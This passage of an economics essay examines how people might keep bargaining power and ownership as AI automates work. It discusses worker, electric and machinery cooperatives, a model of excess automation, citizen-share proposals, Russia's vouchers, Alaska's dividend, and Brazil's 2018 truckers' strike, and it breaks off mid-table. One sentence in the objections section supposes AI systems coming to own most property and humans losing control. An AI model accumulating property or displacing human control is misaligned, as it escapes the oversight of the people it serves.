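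The cooperatives reduce this risk by sharing some of their profits and losses. Many belong to industrial groups that pool part of each year's results. They also pay about a tenth of their profits into a common fund for investment, and smaller amounts into funds for education and for helping firms with losses. The group's bank, founded in 1959, channelled local savings into new cooperatives when an ordinary bank might have turned them down.

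Members share work as well as money. When one cooperative has too few orders, it can send members to another that needs people, and the group's own social insurance body helps pay for moves, retraining and unemployment benefits. If a factory needs 200 fewer people and ten other cooperatives each have 20 vacancies, nobody has to lose a job. This works well when demand falls for one product, such as washing machines, but not for others, such as buses. It would work much less well if AI or robots let every cooperative do without a tenth of its workforce at the same time, because none would have vacancies for the others' members.

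Pooling also depends on successful firms agreeing to stay. In December 2022, members of the lift maker Orona and the industrial group Ulma, which together brought in roughly 15% of Mondragon's sales, voted to leave it. They wanted more control over their own businesses, and each cooperative was free to go. A profitable cooperative, unlike a struggling one, can therefore leave and survive on its own, which limits how much the group can ask it to contribute.

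### The failure of Fagor

Fagor Electrodomésticos, the group's oldest industrial cooperative, made fridges, cookers and washing machines. In 2005 it bought Brandt, a larger French rival, largely with borrowed money. Spain's housing crash then destroyed much of the demand for new kitchens, while competitors in Asia and eastern Europe pushed prices down. Fagor's sales fell by about a third between 2007 and 2012.

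Members cut their own pay, and the other cooperatives put in large sums to keep the firm going. By the autumn of 2013, Fagor needed about another €170 million. The other cooperatives refused to provide it because they no longer believed the business could recover. Fagor, which employed about 5,600 people worldwide, filed for insolvency with debts of more than €800 million.

Mondragon kept its promise of work after Fagor collapsed. Within a few years, the group had moved most of the roughly 1,900 Basque members into other cooperatives or early retirement. But the members lost the capital in their accounts, and many also lost money they had voluntarily lent to the firm, so a member in her fifties could keep earning a wage and still lose most of her retirement savings.

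Fagor's employees in France and Poland worked for subsidiaries and were not members, so they had no vote and no right to move to another cooperative. Mondragon has relied heavily on such workers as it has expanded. Basque law limits how much of a cooperative's own work permanent employees who are not members can do, but the limit does not cover workers in its subsidiaries. The group has tried to extend membership to some of them, but foreign law and some workers' reluctance to invest have made this difficult.

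A cooperative's members can benefit from hiring non-members, because they don't have to share profits or votes with them and can lay them off first in a slump. The firm may still look like a cooperative from outside, but a growing part of its workforce is in the same position as employees at a conventional firm.

### The cost of equipment per member

Worker cooperatives are rare even though they perform reasonably well. By Benveniste's figures, Italy had 17,857 of them in 2021, employing 3% of private-sector workers. The United States had only 364 in an earlier count, with 6,734 workers. One likely reason is that members have to raise the capital, which is much harder in some industries than in others.

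Suppose a workshop has 100 members and needs $100,000 of equipment for each, or $10 million in all. An automated plant making the same goods needs $20 million of equipment but only ten operators.

| | Workshop | Automated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Total equipment | $10 million | $20 million |
| Members | 100 | 10 |
| Equipment per member | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Each member's own money, if a bank lends 70% | $30,000 | $600,000 |

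The total cost of equipment has only doubled, but the cost per member has risen twentyfold. A skilled worker might save or borrow $30,000, but very few could put up $600,000, and those who could would have little need for an operator's job.

Even workers who have the money may not want to risk it. In the 1980s several of the more profitable plywood cooperatives advertised shares at over $80,000, which for many buyers would have been most of their wealth. A woman who puts $80,000 into the mill where she works loses her job and her savings together if the mill closes. If she had bought shares in many other companies, she would still have most of the $80,000 to live on while she looked for work. Her share in the mill gives her more control over her job, but it makes her outside option worse when she needs it.

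Craig and Pencavel found that membership shares tended to sell for well below what they were worth in extra earnings. They thought the most likely explanation was that buyers had trouble raising the money. If so, workers were missing out on good investments because they were not already rich.

Banks are wary of lending to worker cooperatives for specialized machinery because the members might pay themselves high wages and leave the bank with equipment nobody else wants. A bank can ask for other collateral, but workers rarely have much. If it asks for a say in big decisions instead, the workers no longer fully control the firm. Banks that lent to the plywood mills usually took a mortgage on the plant or its stock, or capped members' pay. The most common outside lender was the federal Small Business Administration, which lent to the mills only if they could show that private lenders had refused.

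The Uruguayan results fit this explanation. Burdín found that worker-managed firms in services, which generally need less equipment, were 46% less likely to close than conventional ones, but found no significant difference in manufacturing and transport. The Italian results fit less well. After adjusting for industry, Pencavel and colleagues found unusually many cooperatives with very little capital per worker, but also unusually many with a lot. So workers can own capital-intensive firms, particularly where the law gives them tax breaks and requires them to build up reserves, as Italy's does. But a new cooperative starts without a reserve and needs years of profits to build one.

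### When the members' jobs disappear

A bank or a government could solve the shortage of capital by lending the ten operators all $20 million. If the plant did well, the operators would become very rich, but the other 90 people who used to do the work would own none of it, because a worker cooperative gives ownership only to the people who work there.

An existing cooperative can shrink without firing anyone by not replacing members who retire. Suppose 100 members share $6 million a year, or $60,000 each. New machines cost $1 million a year and let half the members do all the work. If everyone stays, each member gets $50,000 for half the hours. If the cooperative instead doesn't replace the next 50 members who retire, the remaining 50 eventually get $100,000 each, before the cost of repaying the retirees' capital. Members therefore have a strong reason to stop admitting new ones, especially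 if they expect to be among those who stay.

Olympia Veneer, the first plywood cooperative, ended similarly for a different reason. It bought back the shares of members who left and replaced them with non-member employees. By the early 1950s only a few of its workers were shareholders, and in 1954 it sold out to United States Plywood, a conventional company. The business had been extremely profitable, so the remaining owners did well from the sale.

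Laws can slow this down. In Uruguay a worker cooperative loses its tax advantages if its permanent employees number more than 20% of its members. In Italy at least half of the wages must go to members. Such rules stop members from hiring a large workforce that has no vote, but they don't help people replaced by machines.

An essay in The New Republic argues that retraining and compensation are only stopgaps, and that people who lose their work to AI should become "owners of the capital that replaced them". A cooperative could try this by letting members keep their shares and votes after their jobs disappeared. But if 90 of its 100 members lost their jobs, it would have ten workers and 90 outside shareholders, and would no longer be a worker cooperative in any useful sense. This arrangement would also help only people who worked there when the jobs were automated, and not their children. Reaching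 everyone else would take something like a national fund or a share for every citizen.

### Would profit-sharing slow automation?

Employees who own only part of a firm can still share in its profits, and their stake might also make the firm more cautious about replacing people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical model of an industry whose workers are also its customers.

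In the model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings on wages. The worker then spends less, which reduces sales across the industry, but the firm loses only its own share of those sales. With seven equal firms, it bears a seventh of the loss. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best even for the firms' owners as a group. A monopolist would not, because it would bear the whole loss.

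The equations are short. Let *s* be the saving from automating one task, *ℓ* the spending lost when a worker loses that task, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. Then:

share of tasks each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

share that would maximize the firms' total profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

In one example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suppose that AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, that displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and that workers spend half their income on the industry's products. As fractions of the wage, the saving *s* is 0.7 and the lost spending *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With seven firms and *k* equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would make more profit if each automated 35%.

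Profit-sharing reduces the excess because falling sales also shrink the profits that workers receive and spend, so a firm that lays people off loses more of its own sales than before. If workers receive a fraction *ε* of profits and spend a fraction *λ* of that in the industry, the *N* in the first equation becomes *N* − *λε*(*N* − 1). With the same numbers, the effect is small.

| Share of profits that goes to workers | Share of tasks automated |
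|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Half | 64% |
| All | 61% |
| Best for the firms as a group | 35% |

Firms also wouldn't adopt profit-sharing by choice in this model. Workers spend 50 cents of every dollar they receive from a firm on the industry's products, and that firm gets back about 7 cents. A government could require profit-sharing, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that only a tax on automation would completely remove the excess automation. In this example, a firm would pay a tax of 30% of the wage for each task it automated.

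These results depend on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they found better-paid jobs, firms in the model would automate too little. The basic version leaves out anything a central bank might do to restore lost spending, and it treats profit-sharing only as income, whereas members of a cooperative also have votes. They might well reject a machine that would put half of them out of work, even if it raised profits. But if competitors bought the machine and cut their prices, the members would have to accept lower pay to keep their jobs, much as the plywood workers did when prices fell.

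### How farmers came to own the power lines

Customers can own a firm without working there. In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. Private companies had wired the towns, but farms were far apart. A mile of line might serve three families in the countryside, compared with hundreds in a city.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 to lend money for rural lines, and Congress gave it a firmer legal basis the next year. Officials had expected private utilities to do most of the borrowing. When the utilities showed little interest, farmers formed cooperatives to borrow the money instead, usually paying about $5 each to join. The agency also supplied standard designs and engineering advice, which cut the cost of building a line.

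The loans made power lines affordable to people with very little cash. If a mile of line cost $1,000 and served three farms, each farm would have had to pay $333 up front. With a 25-year loan at 3% interest, the three farms would instead have paid about $57 a year in total, or $1.60 a month each, plus the cost of their electricity. By the mid-1950s, more than nine in ten farms had power.

Farmers had a better alternative to private utilities once they could build their own lines. When a cooperative began to organize, some utilities that had long ignored the area put up lines along its most profitable roads. Cooperatives called these "spite lines" because they took the customers a new cooperative most needed. The lines also show that the companies could serve at least some farms when they risked losing them.

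A local cooperative was still too small to build an efficient power station, so it had to buy electricity, often from the same companies that had refused to serve its members. Groups of local cooperatives solved this by forming larger cooperatives that own power stations and long-distance lines. Each larger cooperative belongs to its local cooperatives, which belong to their members.

Customer ownership suits automation much better than worker ownership does. Suppose 20 local cooperatives with 20,000 members each build a power station for $1 billion, and it needs 50 workers. If the workers had to own it, each would need $20 million. Split among the 400,000 customers, the cost is $2,500 each, which they can repay through their bills over decades. The number of owners would stay the same even if new technology cut the staff to five.

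### Prices and votes at electric cooperatives

The United States has nearly 900 electric cooperatives, including more than 60 that generate or transmit power for the others. They serve about 42 million people and cover more than half the country's land area. Because they operate at cost, any surplus belongs to the members, though a cooperative usually keeps it as capital for years or decades before paying it back.

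In federal figures for 2023, households served by cooperatives paid roughly 13 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, while customers of investor-owned utilities paid about 17. Cooperatives charged less even though they had only about eight customers per mile of line, a quarter as many as other utilities. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since they have few customers in California and New England, where power is expensive. They also pay less tax and have preferential access to cheap electricity from federal dams. Still, small rural customers would probably pay much more if a private company charged them the full cost of their own lines.

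Members have less control in practice than on paper. In 2016 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, reported that turnout in board elections was below 10% at more than 70% of the electric cooperatives it had data for. Members can't easily switch to another utility, so voting is their main way to influence the one they have. Low turnout may partly reflect satisfaction, and one vote among 20,000 rarely changes anything. But it also lets a manager and a small group of loyal members control a very large business.

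For years, the board of Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, one of the country's largest, nominated its own candidates and spent members' money freely on travel and pay. Members sued in 2007, newspapers and state politicians took up the case, and the cooperative replaced its leadership and opened up its elections. A court later convicted the former general manager of theft and other crimes. Members' rights were effective once enough members used them, but it took a scandal to get their attention.

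Local cooperatives can also be tied to a supplier they jointly own. Tri-State, which supplies power to cooperatives in several western states, had contracts that ran to 2050 and limited most members to producing 5% of their own electricity. As solar power became cheap, some members wanted to leave. Kit Carson, a cooperative in New Mexico, paid $37 million to get out in 2016. United Power in Colorado left in 2024 after a long dispute and paid more than $600 million. The contracts were long for a good reason, because lenders had relied on them when financing Tri-State's power stations. But they gave each local cooperative a very poor outside option when its needs changed.

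Members of a rural electric cooperative mainly gain a lower bill and a vote that they keep if they lose their jobs. The cooperative doesn't provide them with an income, so a member with no wages would still need money to buy power. Members also get little leverage from threatening to shut down the lines, because they would mostly be cutting off their own electricity. A user cooperative protects people against a supplier that might overcharge or ignore them, but it doesn't make anyone outside the cooperative depend on them.

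### France's shared farm machinery

French farmers use the same idea for tractors and harvesters. Since 1945 they have been able to form cooperatives known as CUMAs, from the French for "cooperative for the use of farm equipment". France has around 10,000 CUMAs, with nearly 200,000 members. Four farmers are enough to start one, and many have a few dozen members.

Members usually put in capital according to how much they expect to use a machine, then pay by the hour or hectare. Suppose a combine harvester costs €400,000 and can harvest 600 hectares in a season. Twenty farmers with 30 hectares each could share it for €20,000 of capital apiece and use it as fully as a large estate would. This removes much of the cost disadvantage of a small farm.

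Farmers who share a machine have to decide who uses it first. Wheat ripens at about the same time on neighbouring farms, and a storm can ruin the crop of whoever harvests last. CUMAs handle this with agreed rotas, and some employ drivers so that the machine can work long days. Members typically commit to using a machine for several years, because the others would have to cover the loan if one backed out.

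A CUMA, a cooperative through which farmers share machinery, works well partly because its members already own land and sell crops. Sharing machines lowers their costs but doesn't give them more leverage over the grain merchant. They also depend on the manufacturer for parts and software, as a single owner would, although a cooperative replacing several tractors may get a better price.

### Shared computers and AI models

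Sharing a computer could help with the main weakness of running AI at home, that the machine sits idle. Suppose 20 households each pay $200 toward a $4,000 machine that could run Qwen3.8 27B. If each household uses it 5% of the time, it is busy all day, and the cost per million tokens falls from $42 for one household alone to about $2.10. Requests would bunch up in the evening, but the machine can answer several at once. The households would pay about as much as customers of a typical hosting company. They would also keep the privacy and independence of a home model, though they would have to trust whoever looked after the machine.

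A few cooperatives and volunteer groups already run AI services. Transkribus, which turns images of handwritten documents into text, grew out of European-funded research at the University of Innsbruck. Since 2019 it has belonged to READ-COOP, a cooperative whose members include archives, universities and individual researchers. Well over 100,000 people have registered to use it. It suits a user cooperative because archives need the same specialized tool, few could afford to build it alone, and they can improve it by contributing transcribed pages.

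AI Horde, a looser arrangement that began in 2022, lets volunteers lend their graphics cards to generate images and text for others. In return they earn points called kudos, which move their own requests up the queue. Its rules forbid selling kudos, so contributors get a useful service but no income. Anyone can use it without owning a powerful computer, although those without kudos may have to wait.

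A user cooperative would find it much harder to compete at the frontier. It could spread the cost of computers over millions of members, as electric cooperatives do with power stations, but computers don't last nearly as long as power lines. At 3% interest, $1,000 of line costs about $57 a year over 25 years, while $1,000 of computing equipment that is worthless after three years costs about $354 a year. The models that run on it may fall behind even sooner. Members would have to keep paying for replacements and depend on a few chipmakers to supply them. A government that wanted to repeat the success of the 1930s could lend the money for the first generation of machines, but would have to be ready to lend again within a few years.

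## Giving every citizen shares

A customers' cooperative would struggle to keep buying new AI computers, but ordinary people could own part of the companies that already buy them. Shares avoid the main weakness of owning a machine at home, because when a data centre can run a model more cheaply than a household can, its shareholders profit from the difference. Unlike members of a worker cooperative, shareholders don't have to find customers, order parts or work at the firm. But they don't control the machines, so their income depends on who votes the shares and who can stop the payments.

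### Cash, public funds and personal shares

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main ways of sharing an automated economy's income by how much control they give people over its capital. They take AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to include robots that can do physical work. Philanthropy gives people the least control, since the owners of the robots decide how much to hand over. A universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone cash, gives a little more, because voters can choose politicians who will tax and regulate the firms. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and distributes the dividends, gives more again. The state can vote as a shareholder as well as make laws, and it still collects its dividends if a firm moves abroad.

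Under universal basic capital, each person owns the shares in their own name, perhaps with limits on selling them. People vote their shares and collect dividends directly, not through the state. In the strongest version on the list, citizens could also shut down particular machines.

Trammell and Ho add that control has more than one dimension. If a public fund holds 30% of a company, the managers have to pay attention to it. If 300 million citizens hold the same 30% separately, each has a ten-millionth of 1% of the votes and little reason to read the company's accounts. They have a firmer claim to their dividends than they would through the fund, but less influence over the firm unless they find a way to vote together.

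People who want more than a basic income usually worry that politicians will stop paying citizens whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because pensioners have the support of their working children and of workers who expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, people living on the payments could still vote but would lack those allies.

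A government could give citizens cash and let them buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out the shares instead. Many people would save too little, the state may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and wide ownership may stop a few very rich people from gaining too much political influence. The last reason matters most for bargaining power. Someone who spends the cash on a holiday instead of shares makes ownership slightly more concentrated, but nearly all the harm falls on other people, so she has little reason to consider it.

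### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would create a very large public fund. The bill covers developers of large models, data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robotics. Those with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. A person who owned 10% of such a company would end up with 5%. The government would get half of every class of share, so founders should not be able to keep control through shares with extra votes.

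A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but could not pass one alone. The directors it chose could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit.

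In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund each year, or about $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. But Congress would have to approve the payments, and could spend the money on health care or housing instead. The bill also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would presumably have to come from dividends, which fast-growing companies often don't pay.

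Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that the plan would drive AI companies abroad. Their concern has some support in the bill, which would require a company to give the government a free share for every new share it issued. If a company worth $100 billion raised $10 billion by selling shares at a fair price, the government's half would rise from $50 billion to $55 billion, while the other existing owners' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion. Those owners would lose half of whatever the company raised, which would give them a strong reason to borrow instead or expand elsewhere.

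The general idea has support in both parties. The Tom's Hardware article *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said that President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers that to handing out cash.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a smaller, voluntary plan. If stockholders approve, the company would commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value tripled, the fund could hold 9% or 13%, depending on whether each rise is measured from the previous step or from the baseline. The fund might give money to charities or directly to groups such as workers who have lost out because of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026)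 reports that the company puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, including earlier pledges by its founders and employees.

The public would have no say in this fund. It is wholly owned by Anthropic, which had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money when EconoTimes published *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* in October 2026. Anthropic's board would presumably make the final decisions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a trust elects four of the seven directors, and that the trustees choose their own successors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of that vote. The fund probably can't vote its shares, because Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally stops companies from voting their own shares through subsidiaries.

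Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written about a basic income, which governments could pay for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains taxes.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund. According to EconoTimes, the fund would invest in a broad range of assets, including AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI left how to finance it for later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further in a 2021 essay, suggesting an annual tax on large companies of 2.5% of their value, payable in shares, and distributing both cash and shares to every adult.

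In 2024 Altman also floated "universal basic compute", under which everyone would get a slice of the computing power that runs a future AI model, to use, sell or give away. Anyone who sold their slice would in effect receive a cash payment at the market price. A million tokens a day from Qwen3.8 27B, for example, would be worth about $800 a year at the median host's price. The price of computing tends to fall, so a fixed amount would lose value, though a fixed share of the total might not.

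| Proposal | Who would vote the shares | Who could stop the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | A federal commission of seven | Congress, by not approving a payment |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Probably nobody | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Whoever the government put in charge | A later government |
| Universal basic compute | There would be no shares | The company running the computers, unless a law bound it |

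None of these four would put shares in citizens' own names. Russia did something close to that in the 1990s.

### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, the Russian government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. Nearly all of the country's 148 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, often the one they worked for, put it into an investment fund, or sell it. By the middle of 1994, when the vouchers expired, the government had used them to privatize around 15,000 medium-sized and large companies.

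People sold about a quarter of the vouchers and handed roughly a third to some 600 investment funds, though estimates vary. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, wiping out most families' savings, so many people needed the money at once. A voucher usually fetched $5 to $20. All vouchers were identical, so a buyer who wanted thousands never needed any particular seller. Many of the funds later collapsed or paid nothing, and their millions of small investors could do little about it.

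Most of the shares went to people inside the companies. In roughly three-quarters of firms, the staff chose an option that let them buy 51% of the voting shares cheaply, and by 1994 managers and workers together owned around two-thirds of the average privatized firm. The employees were owners on paper, but in practice the managers were in charge. A worker who voted against her boss could lose her job. Managers also bought shares cheaply from workers who hadn't received their wages, and many kept the shareholder register themselves. In 1994 the Krasnoyarsk aluminium smelter deleted a London metals trader's stake of nearly 20% from its register.

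The biggest fortunes did not come mainly from vouchers. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks against its remaining stakes in oil and metals companies. When it didn't repay them, the banks sold the stakes in auctions they ran themselves, mostly to their own affiliates. One bank, Menatep, got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million, a small fraction of its stock market value two years later. By 2003, 22 business groups accounted for nearly 40% of sales in the industries a World Bank survey covered.

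The vouchers probably didn't cause the concentration of ownership that followed, but they did very little to prevent it. People who had sold their vouchers had no stake left to defend. Most of the rest held small stakes in firms or funds whose managers could ignore small investors, and the courts were too weak to help. A personal share is harder for a government to cancel than a benefit, but its owner still needs someone to enforce the rights that come with it.

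### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature can't spend. Since 1982 the state has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, starting at $1,000. Children qualify, as do newcomers after a full calendar year. Residents have never had shares to sell, so nobody could buy up other people's claims, and these have stayed equally spread for more than four decades.

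The size of Alaska's payment was less secure. For years the legislature followed a formula based on the fund's average earnings. Then oil prices fell and left the state with a large deficit, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. The court held that the constitution protected the fund's principal, but that the dividend was ordinary spending, which the legislature had to approve each year and the governor could veto.

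Politicians have since set the amount each year. The Senate bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first dividend in 1982. The old formula would have paid about $3,800.

The dividend was cut even though it was extremely popular. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who promised to restore the full dividend and pay back what residents had missed, but the legislature refused. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so a bigger dividend leaves less for schools and roads unless the state introduces one of those taxes. The cuts therefore show that a payment which needs yearly approval has to compete with other government spending. They aren't evidence that rulers abandoned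 people they no longer needed.

Sanders's fund would have the same weakness. A constitutional guarantee of the dividend as well as the principal would be safer, but it would force the government to cut services or raise taxes in a bad year.

### Shares that Alaska Natives could not sell

Alaska has also tried personal shares with strict limits on sale. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring $962.5 million and about 44 million acres, roughly an eighth of the state. Most of this went to twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations. Eligible people alive at the time typically got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many also got shares in a village corporation. They could not sell their shares for 20 years.

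As 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the shares and gain control of the land. Congress changed the law so that the ban on selling shares would continue unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and no regional corporation has done so. Owners can still leave shares to their heirs or give them to close relatives. Regional corporations must also share 70% of their income from timber and minerals with one another, which helps people in regions with little of either.

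The restrictions kept the land in Native hands, and in one region the land gave its owners considerable leverage. NANA, the corporation for northwest Alaska, owns the ground under Red Dog, one of the world's largest zinc mines. The mining company Cominco could not dig there without NANA's consent. Under their 1982 agreement, NANA's share of the mine's net proceeds reached 25% in 2007 and rises by five percentage points every five years until it reaches 50%. NANA's shareholders also get preference for jobs. An AI company has more choice about where to build a data centre than Cominco had about where to mine zinc, so landowners would rarely get such good terms from it.

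The same restrictions also prevented owners from selling their shares to pay for an operation or a house. The corporations could not raise money by selling shares to outside investors, and bad managers were protected from takeovers. The economist Steve Colt calculated that between 1973 and 1993 the regional corporations lost about $380 million in their own business operations, or 80% of their starting cash. One of them, Bering Straits, went bankrupt in 1986. Several have since done very well, partly from natural resources and partly because they get preference for federal contracts.

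Children born after 1971 got no shares unless they inherited some or the existing shareholders voted to issue new ones. About half of the regional corporations have issued new shares, even though this spreads the dividends over more people. In the others, a person's stake still depends heavily on when she was born and what her relatives left her.

### Why equal shares might not stay equal

Personal shares that people can sell or save would probably become unequal even without corrupt managers or sudden inflation. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove a limit on inequality. When the rich save and invest, they add tools to the economy, but tools need workers, and each worker can use only so many. Each new tool therefore earns less than the last, while workers become more valuable because they have more tools to use. This has helped keep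 the capital share, the part of national income paid to owners of assets, between 20% and 40% in rich countries for most of modern history.

Robots that can work without people aren't limited by a shortage of workers. Their owners can keep adding more without driving down what each one earns, so the share of income going to capital heads towards 100%. People's incomes would then depend almost entirely on what they own, which varies widely in the United States.

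| American households, by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house near Kansas City will gain much value from automation, since nobody needs it to build or run robots.

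Differences in saving then widen the gaps. Suppose two families each have $100,000, earn a 10% return and have no other income. If one saves half of that income and the other saves 90%, their capital grows by 5% and 9% a year, respectively. After 50 years the first family has $1.15 million and the second has $7.44 million, about 6.5 times as much.

To achieve this, the thriftier family has to live on less. It spends $1,000 in the first year while the other spends $5,000, and its yearly spending takes about 43 years to catch up. Saving is much easier for the rich. A family with $1 billion can save 90% of its income and still spend $10 million in the first year, whereas a family with $100,000 earns only $10,000 and will probably need to spend all of it, in which case its capital never grows.

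Rich families can also earn higher returns, because some investments are open only to large investors. With a return of 12% instead of 10%, the family that saves 90% would end up with $16.9 million. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms, whose shares the public can't buy on a stock exchange, have increased their share of American corporate capital from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. A citizen with a small personal account could not make these restricted investments, but a citizens' fund could make them on everyone's behalf.

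### Objections to the argument

Labour may remain necessary for longer than the argument assumes. If people keep wanting human teachers, nurses or musicians, and machines are poor substitutes for them, wages could rise as everything else becomes cheap. Trammell and Patel accept this logic but reply that machines only have to offer an alternative that buyers find nearly as good, not take over every job.

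The economist Tom Holden argued to Trammell and Patel that a government could tax what people consume instead of what they own. Both agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would do less harm to saving and growth. But it would let ownership become ever more concentrated, and they worry about the power that comes with ownership as well as the income.

Others doubt that inequality would matter much in such a rich economy. If output grew a thousandfold, a 0.1% tax would be enough to pay everyone as much as today's output per person. This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, but somebody would still have to collect the tax and pay out the money, and the people receiving it might have no way to make them do so.

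Critics have also identified several assumptions behind the argument: people, not AI systems, will keep owning nearly all the capital, and they will still be able to direct investments made by machines far more capable than they are. Courts will also have to enforce property claims of any size, governments will have to do little to redistribute wealth for generations, and humanity will have to survive and stay in charge. These assumptions matter for citizens' shares as well as billionaires' fortunes. If AI systems could own property, they would presumably invest better than people and gradually come to own most of it. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay adds that index funds might not help, because new kinds of capital would appear faster than outside investors could judge them.

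The objection about property rights seems the most important one for this remedy. Personal shares add the most protection under a government that is willing to cut benefits but still respects property, as Alaska's was in 2016. Voters who still control the government can tax the owners of the robots and may not need shares. If rulers ignore both voters and courts, shares are worthless, like the stake that Krasnoyarsk's managers deleted. The case for shares is therefore narrower than supporters tend to suggest.

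### Taxes and limits on sale

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes. They admit that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in an automated economy would depend on saving. They think taxing large inheritances would do less damage, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

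The greater difficulty is that investors can move capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one in about a decade. At a 100% return, which Trammell and Patel consider possible in a fully automated economy, this takes less than a year. They therefore want countries to agree on a common tax, though they expect this to be very hard. Land can't move, but all natural resources earn only around 5% of the world's income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

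Governments could also restrict what people do with their wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that a minimum rate of spending would stop the thriftiest people's fortunes from outgrowing everyone else's, and that a maximum might be needed to stop poorer people from using up assets that they and their heirs will have to live on. Banning citizens from selling their shares would have much the same effect as a maximum. Trammell and Ho point out a precedent in American law, which already forbids people to borrow against their future Social Security pensions.

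A ban on selling the shares would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Sanders's $7 trillion comes to about $20,600 for each American. If a woman held that much in her own name and it paid 5% a year, she would get about $1,000 a year. If she also had $20,600 of credit-card debt at 20% interest, selling the shares to repay it would save her more than $4,000 a year in interest. Unless she expected the shares to rise very quickly, she would do better to sell, but a ban would stop her from using them to repay the debt.

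One compromise would let people sell a small part of their holding each year, but only back to the public fund. The fund could then give those shares to newborns, along with shares it received from inheritance taxes. People would still end up with unequal amounts, but each generation would start with some shares, which the Alaska Native settlement did not provide for those born after 1971.

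## Withholding machines: truckers' strikes and citizens' off-switches

Shareholders can vote and collect dividends, but few could stop the machines. Workers can come close to doing so by striking, and much of their bargaining power has come from this. Truck drivers are a good test of whether owners of machines can strike too, because many own the truck they drive. In May 2018 Brazil's truckers stopped work for eleven days and paralysed much of the country.

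### Eleven days without trucks

Trucks carry over 60% of Brazil's cargo, or 90% excluding crude oil and iron ore, according to the Brazil Institute at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Self-employed drivers, who may own up to three trucks, outnumber employed ones by 546,499 to 344,231. These figures come from *The ambiguity of working class interests in Brazilian road transport* (2025), a study based partly on interviews with drivers and union officials.

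After a change of government in 2016, the state oil company, Petrobras, began to pass on changes in world oil prices without delay. Diesel prices rose sharply in 2018, and owner-drivers, who already complained of low freight rates, had to pay for their own fuel. Two national associations of self-employed truckers called a stoppage starting on 21 May. It grew to 400,000 truckers and more than 700 roadblocks.

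| Date in 2018 | What failed | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Some large airports had a day's fuel left; food and petrol prices jumped | Petrobras cut diesel by 10% for 15 days |
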